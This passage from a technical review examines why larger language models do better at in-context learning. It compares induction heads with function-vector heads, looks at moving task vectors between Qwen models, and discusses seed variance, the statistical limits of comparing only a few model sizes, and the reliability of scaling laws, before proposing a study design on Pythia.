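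The researchers removed between 1 and 20% of the heads. Without the exclusion rule, removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, and removing induction heads lowered it more than removing random heads. With the rule, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters had about as little effect as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. The two kinds of head had similar effects in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, and the gap between them widened with model size. The findings held when the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with the output of another random head.

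This supports the explanation that models of different sizes rely on different components. Part of the widening gap could still come from the design of the test, because a less accurate model has less accuracy to lose. If removing function-vector heads always halved accuracy, a model at 20% would lose 10 points and a model at 60% would lose 30. But this floor effect can't explain why removing induction heads becomes almost harmless in larger models, because it would hide damage in the smaller ones.

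The exclusion rule is also less strict for small models. The top 2% is one of the 70M model's 48 heads, but about 20 heads in a model with 1,024. The 70M model may have several heads that do both jobs, and the rule protects only one of them. Removing its other induction heads could then damage the task representation too, and the two kinds of head would seem equally important. Repeating the test with a fixed threshold on the function-vector score instead of a fixed percentage would show how much this matters.

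### Function-vector scores and head dimension

Yin and Steinhardt found no clear trend in function-vector scores with model size. Pythia 70M and Llama 2 7B had very low scores, while Pythia 1B and 1.4B had the highest maximum scores. If larger models depended more on function-vector heads because each head was stronger, the scores should have risen with size. A larger model could still depend more on these heads as a group, even if no single head has a greater effect, because it can use more of them.

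The researchers suggest that head dimension may explain the uneven scores, since Pythia 1B and 1.4B have wider heads than other models with similar parameter counts. A second experiment weakly supports this explanation. The researchers built a function vector for each of 40 tasks from the top 2% of heads and added it a third of the way through each model's layers, in prompts with shuffled answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy in every model except Pythia 2.8B, whose heads are narrow for its size.

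The evidence for this idea is preliminary. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B have the same number of layers and heads, but the larger model also has wider heads, so comparing them can't separate the effect of head dimension from that of model size. Pythia 1B is more useful because it has fewer parameters than the 1.4B model but heads twice as wide. Llama 2 7B is a counterexample. It matches Pythia 6.9B in layers, heads and head dimension, so its low score must have another cause, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest other differences in architecture. A direct test would train models with the same depth and width but divide the width into different numbers of heads.

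Induction heads also develop earlier than function-vector heads. Across the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and their scores kept rising afterwards. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, but the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether function-vector heads combine induction with other functions, but removing the ones with low induction scores still hurt accuracy, which is evidence against this.

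A model with little training may therefore rely on induction heads for tasks that a well-trained model of the same size performs with function-vector heads. The Pythia models were all trained for the same number of steps, so comparing them is a better test of the effect of size here than comparing models from different families.

### Why earlier work pointed to induction heads

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) had instead proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Their evidence came from 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, induction heads formed in every model with more than one layer. In the same period, the token-loss difference (how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th) rose from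 below 0.15 to about 0.4.

They also intervened on the architecture. An induction head normally needs help from a head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the position after it. Olsson and colleagues made this unnecessary by changing the keys, the vectors that heads compare to decide where to attend. For each position j, they blended the key with the one before it:

new key(j) = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j − 1)

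where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns for each head. One-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, now developed it, and models with more layers developed it earlier. Finally, removing induction heads from small models without feed-forward blocks eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

Yin and Steinhardt attribute the disagreement mainly to the measure used, because in their larger models induction heads matter more than function-vector heads for the token-loss difference but less for few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues found that the token-loss difference settled at about 0.4 across many model sizes, so it is also a poor measure of the advantage of larger models.

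The overlap between the two kinds of head helps explain why some later studies, which did measure few-shot accuracy, also found that induction heads mattered. Yin and Steinhardt found the same when they did not apply an exclusion rule.

Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their largest models and described their evidence for those models as correlational. They argued that many measurements changed smoothly from small to large models, so the simplest explanation was that the mechanism stayed the same. The 12-model study is evidence against that inference, at least for few-shot accuracy. The two studies agree fairly well on small models, where both found that removing induction heads considerably worsened performance.

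Part of the disagreement may also be about terminology. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by how they copy repeated random sequences, but thought the same heads also did more abstract matching. A head that starts out copying and later represents tasks would be consistent with their account, but Yin and Steinhardt would count it as a function-vector head once its induction score had fallen.

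### Moving a task vector from a 72B model to a 7B model

A more direct way to test whether larger models have better task representations is to give a larger model's representation to a smaller model. This is difficult because the two models' hidden states have different lengths. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found a way to do it and report that task vectors from Qwen2.5-72B raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 6.4 points.

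Their vectors differ from the ones described so far. They work at the last layer and depend on the query. For a single model, the researchers run 256 unlabeled queries with and without demonstrations and record how the demonstrations change the final hidden state. They then fit a matrix W that predicts this change from the state without demonstrations:

h(few-shot) − h(zero-shot) ≈ W · h(zero-shot)

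For a new query, the model runs without demonstrations and adds W · h(zero-shot) to its final hidden state.

Kwon and colleagues transfer a vector between the two Qwen models through their token scores, which avoids having to match the lengths of their hidden states. Because the models share a tokenizer, both score the same set of tokens. The researchers fit a matrix that uses the small model's hidden state to predict the large model's few-shot scores minus the small model's zero-shot scores. Suppose that, for a film review, the small model gives scores of 1.0 for "positive" and 1.5 for "negative", while the large model, given demonstrations, gives 4.0 and 1.0. The matrix should then produce corrections of about +3.0 and −0.5. The method can't be used without modification on models with different tokenizers.

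The table shows percentage accuracy on three of the eight classification datasets and the average over all eight. Each prompt contained ten demonstrations, or 14 for DBPedia, which has 14 classes.

| Dataset | 7B, own vector | 7B, vector from 72B | 7B, few-shot | 72B, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subj (subjective or objective sentences) | 66.5 | 90.2 | 76.0 | 95.8 |
| DBPedia (types of article) | 77.2 | 92.7 | 83.5 | 95.6 |
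| TREC (question types) | 84.3 | 71.2 | 87.0 | 75.4 |
| Average of eight | 73.6 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 84.3 |

The 6.4-point improvement is relative to the small model's own vectors. On average, the transferred vectors did slightly worse than giving the small model the demonstrations. They helped most where the large model had the biggest advantage with ordinary few-shot prompts, and they hurt on TREC, where the large model was less accurate than the small one.

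This is weak evidence that the large model encodes the task better. The matrix is trained on the large model's answers to 256 queries, much like a small classifier, so it may encode much of how to perform the task as well as which task to perform. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the same vector for every query gave an average accuracy of 55.7%, below the zero-shot accuracy of 63.5%, while the matrix reached 75.2%. A useful control would be to fit the matrix to the correct labels for the same queries, because if that worked equally well, the 72B model would have contributed only labels.

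On Subj, the small model classified only 76% of the sentences correctly with demonstrations, although its final hidden state contained enough information to classify about 90% correctly even without them. This suggests that the model's lower accuracy wasn't due to a lack of information about the sentences. It may not have identified which distinction the labels referred to, or may not have mapped that distinction to the right label.

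The same paper shows how much a comparison of model sizes can depend on the type of vector. Average few-shot accuracy rose by 7.0 points from Llama 2 7B to 13B. Accuracy rose by 8.3 points with Kwon and colleagues' own vectors and by 3.6 with Hendel and colleagues' task vectors, but fell by 1.5 with function vectors. The number of heads could explain the fall, because Kwon and colleagues used the top ten heads in both models, whereas Todd and colleagues had used more heads in the larger model.

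Kwon and colleagues also propose a way to judge a vector that doesn't require correct labels:

d = average over queries of Σ P(c | few-shot) · log [P(c | few-shot) / P(c | vector)]

The sum runs over the possible labels c, and d is zero if the vector reproduces the model's few-shot probabilities exactly. Across four types of vector, two models and four datasets, lower d went with higher accuracy, with most correlations stronger than 0.6. Comparing d across model sizes could show whether a vector reproduces the effect of demonstrations equally well in each model, even if the models differ in accuracy.

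### Whether inferring the right task variable helps

These experiments do not show whether better task inference would improve in-context learning. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary transformers with models designed to infer the latent task variable explicitly. If poor task inference limited ordinary transformers, the explicit models should do better. According to Han and colleagues' summary, they performed no better or worse than the ordinary transformers.

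Han and colleagues reply that ordinary transformers learn to encode the task variable without being forced to. On their account, both kinds of model inferred the task about equally well, so the comparison doesn't show that inferring the task is unhelpful.

Their experiment with four regression tasks supports this reply, since an ordinary transformer learned to separate all four. But in another experiment, they trained a transformer on eight tasks in two groups, where tasks within a group depended on some of the same input numbers. It separated the two groups but not the tasks within each group, even by the end of training. An explicit model might have helped there, unless, as they suggest, the transformer could use shared procedures for overlapping tasks.

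Equal accuracy could also mean that the explicit models inferred the task better but couldn't use that information to answer more accurately. The part-of-speech results for Llama 3.1 8B show how this could happen, since naming the task removed most of the uncertainty about it but accuracy rose by only 9 points. Researchers could test the two explanations by measuring task separation in both kinds of model. If Han and colleagues' reply is right, separation should be about equal. If the explicit models separated the tasks better but were no more accurate, the objection would stand.

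The comparison would be more informative at several sizes. If small transformers encode tasks poorly and this limits their accuracy, forcing them to infer the task variable should help them more than it helps large ones. If it doesn't help at any size, even though separation improves, better encoding is unlikely to be the main reason larger models score higher on those tasks.

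## How much two, three or twelve model sizes can show

Most of the studies described so far compare between two and twelve models, and a study of twelve models may cover fewer than twelve sizes. How strongly a trend supports a claim about the effect of size depends on how many sizes were tested, how much models of the same size differ, and whether the claim extends beyond the models tested.

### How often chance produces a trend

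If size has no effect on task decodability (TD), every order of TD scores across models of different sizes is equally likely. With n sizes there are n! = n × (n − 1) × ... × 1 orders, and TD rises at every step in only one of them. The probability of such a rise by chance is therefore 1/2 with two sizes, 1/6 with three and 1/120 with five.

These probabilities hold for one measure and one direction chosen in advance. The probabilities double if the researcher would also have reported a steady fall as a finding. If the researcher tries six unrelated measures on three models, the chance that at least one rises steadily is 1 − (5/6)⁶, or 67%.

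Researchers often report a linear correlation between a score and the logarithm of model size. To pass a two-sided test at the 5% level, the correlation must exceed

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t is the critical value of Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. This value is 12.7 for three models but only 2.23 for twelve.

| Model sizes | Chance of a steady rise | Correlation needed |
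|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | No test possible, since two points always lie on a line |
| 3 | 1 in 6 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 1 in 120 | 0.878 |
| 7 | 1 in 5,040 | 0.754 |
| 12 | 1 in 479 million | 0.576 |

A test that uses only the order of the scores needs at least five sizes. With four, a perfect order in either direction occurs by chance 2 times in 24, or 8%.

Failing the test is weak evidence that size has no effect. If the true correlation is 0.8, a study of seven sizes has roughly a 60% chance of passing, and a study of twelve has roughly a 90% chance.

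### Sixty scores from five models

Han and colleagues measured TD on twelve tasks in five models, which gives sixty scores but only five model sizes. With five observations, a correlation between model size and TD must reach 0.878 to be significant at the 5% level (two-sided). Treating the sixty scores as independent observations would wrongly lower that threshold to 0.254.

More prompts and tasks make each model's score more precise, but they don't show what another model of the same size would have scored. The variance of one model's average score has two parts:

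variance = σ_M² + σ_P² / n

Here σ_P²/n is the error variance from using n prompts, and σ_M is how far a model typically falls from the trend because of factors such as a lucky training run or an unusual shape. Suppose accuracy is about 50% and σ_M is 2 percentage points. The total standard error is 5.4 points with 100 prompts and 2.1 with 10,000. Adding more prompts can't bring it below 2.

Extra tasks have the same limitation, because all the scores of one model come from the same training run. If k models each do m tasks, the scores are worth about

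k · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent observations of size, where ρ is the share of the remaining variation that scores from one model have in common. For Han and colleagues' design, ρ = 0.5 gives about nine observations and ρ = 1 gives five. Even with the lower value of ρ, the researcher has only five models from which to estimate how much models vary. More tasks are still worthwhile, because they show whether a trend holds beyond one or two of them.

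### Comparisons within families

Pooling several families can also produce a correlation between size and TD that doesn't exist within any of them. Suppose an older family has models of 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters, all with a TD of 0.4, and a newer family has models of 10, 30 and 100 billion, all with a TD of 0.6. Size makes no difference in either family, but the correlation across all six models is 0.77. To avoid this, a researcher can subtract each family's average from its sizes and scores, then check whether models that are large for their family also score high for their family.

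Each family average uses one degree of freedom, so Han and colleagues' two Llama 3.1 and three Gemma 2 models leave two for a shared slope, which raises the required correlation to 0.950. If size had no effect, there would still be a 1/12 chance (1/2 × 1/6) that TD would rise at every step in both families. Among Yin and Steinhardt's twelve models, Llama 2 7B is the only one of its family, so it adds nothing to a comparison within families. For the other eleven, from Pythia and GPT-2, the required correlation is 0.632.

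A mixed-effects model is a regression that handles this nesting of scores within models and models within families. For task t and model m of family f, it can take the form

y(f, m, t) = a + b · x(f, m) + F(f) + M(f, m) + T(t) + e(f, m, t)

where y is the score and x is the logarithm of the model's size minus the average for its family. The slope b is the effect of interest. F, M and T are offsets for the family, the model and the task, and e is the remaining error. The regression treats M and T as random draws and estimates how widely they vary. Without M, it would count every task as new evidence about size and give b far too small a margin of error. A fuller version also lets the slope differ between tasks.

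Two or three families are too few to estimate how much families vary in general, so it is better to treat F as a fixed number for each family. A model may also lie off the regression's trend by chance or because of its shape, such as the small number of layers in Pythia 1B, and separating these causes requires more than one training run per size.

### A study with twelve checkpoints and two sizes

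*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses twelve Llama 2 checkpoints to model how accuracy depends on training compute and prompt length. The checkpoints are six versions each of the 7B and 13B models, with context limits from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They therefore cover only two parameter counts, 6.5 and 12.7 billion excluding embeddings. Extending the context added less than 0.2% to training compute, so compute also has practically only two values, one about twice the other.

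Their formula multiplies a term for compute by a term for prompt length, with a penalty for prompts that exceed the context limit. The compute term is

1 − exp(−A · (C / C₀)^α)

where C is training compute and A, C₀ and α are constants to fit. A and C₀ affect the result only through the single quantity A / C₀^α, so the term really has two free constants. Two constants can match any two accuracies that rise with compute, which means that a close fit on these checkpoints can't test the shape of the curve. The average errors were indeed small, at 0.010 for arithmetic, 0.037 for common-sense questions and 0.007 for translation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 65,500 test prompts, with up to 511 demonstrations each, are much better evidence about prompt length, which took many values.

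Five models that Montgomery and colleagues left out of the fit provide a better test of the compute term. The table shows the observed score minus the predicted score, in points out of 100.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4 × 10²² | +6.6 | +26.0 | +5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.8 × 10²² | +5.7 | +0.8 | −5.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.0 × 10²³ | +6.9 | +5.1 | +1.7 |
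| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 × 10²³ | −0.2 | −3.1 | −2.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | +2.4 | −9.9 | −5.4 |

The prediction for Llama 2 70B was good, although the model used more than five times as much compute as Llama 2 13B. The predictions for Gemma 2 rise too steeply with model size. On common-sense questions, the 2B model scored 26 points above the prediction and the 27B model scored 10 points below it, so the real improvement was 36 points smaller than predicted. Distillation of the 2B and 9B models may explain part of this difference.

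Some errors that look small are also large relative to the prediction. With the published constants, the formula predicts at most about 10% on arithmetic for Gemma 2 2B, so an error of 6.6 points is more than half of the prediction. Montgomery and colleagues say the test models span three orders of magnitude in compute, but the figures they list differ by a factor of at most 83. They acknowledge that they fitted the curves to a narrow range of compute and that the curves may not hold far beyond it.

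The study also can't isolate the effect of parameter count, because compute depends on both model size and the amount of training text. Training Qwen2.5 0.5B, for example, took more compute than training the much larger Gemma 2 2B.

### How much training runs of the same size differ

A number called the seed determines a model's random initial weights and the order in which it sees the training text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of Pythia with new seeds at each of five sizes: 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M. With the original models, this gives ten runs per size. The five sizes span the same range in which Jiang and colleagues found that larger models tended to have lower task-distance normalized variance (TDNV).

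On tasks where the models did better than chance, larger models were consistently more accurate across seeds. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states to identify parts of speech, names, sentiment and other features also did better on larger models, and their results varied little between seeds. A general improvement with size in this range is therefore unlikely to be luck.

Individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs of the same size using Cohen's kappa:

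κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

At the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If each question has four options and both runs choose each option equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a κ of 0.5 means the runs agree on about 62% of questions. Two runs with the same accuracy can therefore succeed on quite different questions, which matters for a study that tries to explain accuracy prompt by prompt.

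Two of the ten 410M runs also had spikes in their training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. A researcher who picked one 410M run at random would have a one in five chance of getting one of these outliers. Because 410M is at the end of the size range, an outlier there would affect the slope most. The outliers are seeds 3 and 4, and van der Wal and colleagues use seed 0 as their reference, so the original 410M model is probably not one of them.

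The results suggest another explanation for part of the TDNV trend. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy fell at every size except 410M, and it fell most in the smallest models. Earlier research attributes such drops to hidden states with too few dimensions for the output matrix. If the same process also makes task representations in the middle layers less distinct, the small models' high TDNV at the end of training would partly reflect damage from late in training, and the difference between sizes would be smaller at an earlier checkpoint.

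Van der Wal and colleagues did not measure TDNV, and Jiang and colleagues mention no repeated runs in the main text of their paper. But all fifty models are public, so a researcher could calculate TDNV for each one without training anything. One run per size can be picked in 100,000 ways, and the share of these in which TDNV falls with each increase in size would show how much the published trend depends on which runs were chosen.

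The best figures for larger models come from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which describes ten 7B models with the Llama 2 architecture trained on 210 billion tokens. The models differed only in their initial weights. The last column of the table, calculated from the standard deviations, gives the difference that two such models would exceed only 5% of the time.

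| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between runs | Difference exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 10,042 | 0.21 points | 0.6 points |
| ARC-C (science questions) | 1,165 | 0.80 points | 2.2 points |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 | 2.15 points | 6.0 points |

Studies of task vectors often use 50 to 100 queries per task, so COPA is the closest comparison. A 5-point gap between two sizes on one such task could easily come from differences in initial weights. The real variation may be larger, because these ten runs all received the training text in the same order.

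Madaan and colleagues recommend continuous measures, such as the probability of the chosen answer, partly because their ratio of average to standard deviation is much higher than that of accuracy. On COPA, the ratio is 662 for probability and 39 for accuracy. But both averages include the score a model would get by guessing. Subtracting this chance level of 0.5 from each average lowers the ratios to about 46 and 14, which reduces the advantage of probability from a factor of 17 to about 3.

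Finetuning also adds variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that in experiments with LoRA, which Han and colleagues also used, the variation between finetuning runs was roughly twice the error from the limited number of test questions. A study that finetunes models of several sizes therefore needs repeated runs at each size, and a longer test can't replace them.

### When one run succeeds and another fails

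A standard deviation describes the runs poorly if they fall into two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, some runs learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and others failed almost completely. With the same data and settings, performance could rise smoothly with size for one seed and jump suddenly for another.

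Suppose the probability that a run succeeds is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 at four increasing sizes. The average over many runs rises in equal steps. With only one run per size, there is a 54% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, at a size determined by luck. There is also a 39% chance that a larger model fails although a smaller one succeeds. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because the initial weights it produces have no meaningful relation across sizes.

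Zhao and colleagues found the same two groups in a pretrained model. They reset the last attention layer and the output matrix of Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B with 80 seeds, then continued training on news text with 10% of examples from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Some 0.5B runs had accuracy near zero and the others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing, while the 1.5B runs consistently reached about chance or better. The 0.5B runs also formed two groups when measured by loss instead of accuracy, so the scoring rule alone did not create the groups.

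Size still mattered in these experiments. Transformers with one layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were. But some runs succeeded at sizes well below the size at which most runs did. A study with one run per size could therefore mistake the size at which most runs succeed for the minimum size required.

### How reliably accuracy follows a fitted curve

A scaling law is a formula fitted to models of several sizes that predicts the result for another size. Scaling laws work fairly well for loss. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitted more than 1,000 of them to data from 485 models. Different seeds can change loss by up to about 4%, which limits the accuracy of any prediction. The formulas' constants also differed a lot between model families. Choshen and colleagues predicted the loss of a 7B OLMo model from a 1B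 one to within 1%, using the effect of size estimated from other models. For the 175B OPT model, the error was 37% when they predicted from the smallest of three OPT models and 15% when they predicted from the 30B one.

Accuracy on particular tasks is harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, accuracy fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend. The result also depended on the experiment. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in another that offered fewer answer choices. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to show no trend across models with similar losses but did show one across models with a wider range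 of losses.

Recent studies with tighter controls report more predictable results. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute if every model gets the same number of training tokens per parameter. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss corresponded closely to capability, even across architectures, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) similarly describes results as noisy in general but predictions as reliable under controlled conditions.

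These findings are compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues, who say that their conclusion applies to current practice and that better methods may overcome the problem. Pythia models of different sizes are trained on the same data, so the number of tokens per parameter varies. The power law in compute may therefore not apply to them, but the link between loss and capability should. A researcher could compare an early checkpoint of a large Pythia model with the final checkpoint of a smaller one that has the same loss. If their internal representations separate tasks equally well, larger models probably separate tasks better because they are better at predicting text in general. If the larger model still separates them better, size has some further effect.

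Curve-fitting also hides uncertainty when each size has only one run. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) repeats its curve fits with 30 seeds but trains just one model for each combination of size and data. The 30 fits show whether the software finds the same curve each time, but not how far the curve would move if the models were trained again. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), a study of machine translation, estimates this with little compute. It measures how much loss varies between runs (up to 2%), simulates many sets of results with that much noise, and fits a curve to each. The same method would work for TDNV, using the spread among the ten 410M runs as a rough estimate of the spread for larger models.

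### From a difference to a prediction

Claims about model size range from describing a difference between two models to predicting results for an untested one, and each kind needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two models differ | Pythia 6.9B has a higher TD than Pythia 2.8B | The same prompts for both and a margin of error over prompts; several runs of each before attributing the difference to size |
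| A direction within a family | TD rises with size in Pythia | At least five sizes, preferably seven or more, and a slope larger than the variation between runs could produce |
| A fitted law | TD rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in size | Clearly more sizes than constants in the formula, no pattern in the errors, and a better fit than other plausible curves |
| An extrapolation | A 70B model would have a TD of 0.9 | A prediction made before testing a larger model, with a smaller error than simply assuming no further change |

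A common formula for accuracy, y = a · exp(c · x) + b, where x is a measure of loss, has three constants, so it can often fit three points exactly. Three models therefore can't show that it is the right formula. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, has a checklist of what researchers should report, including the number of models, their sizes, the data for each and whether the parameter count includes embeddings.

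By these standards, Jiang and colleagues' experiment supports a direction within Pythia up to 410M, but not an extrapolation to larger models.

### A feasible study

Pythia is the best choice for the main experiment. It has ten public sizes from 14M to 12B, counting the 14M and 31M models, which van der Wal and colleagues include in the family. The five smallest sizes have ten runs each. If the 14M, 31M and 70M models can't do the chosen tasks better than chance, seven sizes remain. The repeated runs make comparisons between the small models much more precise. With one run per size, a difference between 160M and 410M has to exceed 2.8 standard deviations between runs to be distinguishable from random variation, but with ten runs per size, the averages have to differ by only about 0.9 standard deviations.

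The tasks should be easy to confuse with each other, such as naming the next letter and naming the previous one. A pilot should confirm that the small models score above chance and the large ones score below 100%. Every model then gets the same prompts, plus a set with shuffled answers as a control.

The researchers should set the rule for choosing a layer before they see any results. For example, they could test six layers at the same relative depths in every model, choose the one with the highest TD, and report its TD on new prompts. They should also decide in advance how large a rise in TD would matter, such as one that would account for half of the accuracy gap. Otherwise, they could describe an uncertain result as either a rise or no change.

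The main intervention would insert each model's own average state for the correct task. Jiang and colleagues found that an average task vector consistently worked better than vectors from single prompts. Also inserting the average for a wrong task would show whether the model responds to the vector's content. If neither insertion changes the answers at some model size, the method has failed at that size, and the result is not evidence for or against any of the explanations.

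Qwen3's base models are a good second family for replication because they were all pretrained on the same amount of text. Five sizes from 0.6B to 14B would be enough to test the direction the researchers predicted from Pythia. If TD rises in Pythia but not in Qwen3, the claim should be limited to Pythia or to lightly trained models.

The following results would count against each explanation of why larger models score higher.

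| Explanation | Result that would count against it | What to rule out first |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models encode the task more distinctly | Accuracy rises with size but TD does not, or inserting the correct task leaves the accuracy gap as wide as before | TD near its maximum in small models; a task vector that fails in small models |
| Larger models execute the task better | The accuracy gap disappears once every model receives its own state for the correct task | Accuracy near 100% in the large models; an inserted state that already contains the answer |
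| Larger models rely on different components | Removing the same kind of attention head costs every model the same share of its accuracy above chance | Small models with too little accuracy to lose; a different number of heads removed at each size |

The last row needs a second intervention, which could be limited to the two pairs of Pythia models with equal numbers of heads (410M and 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B). Removing the top 2% of heads would then remove the same number from both models in a pair. Researchers who can run only one intervention should insert the task states and leave the question of different components open.
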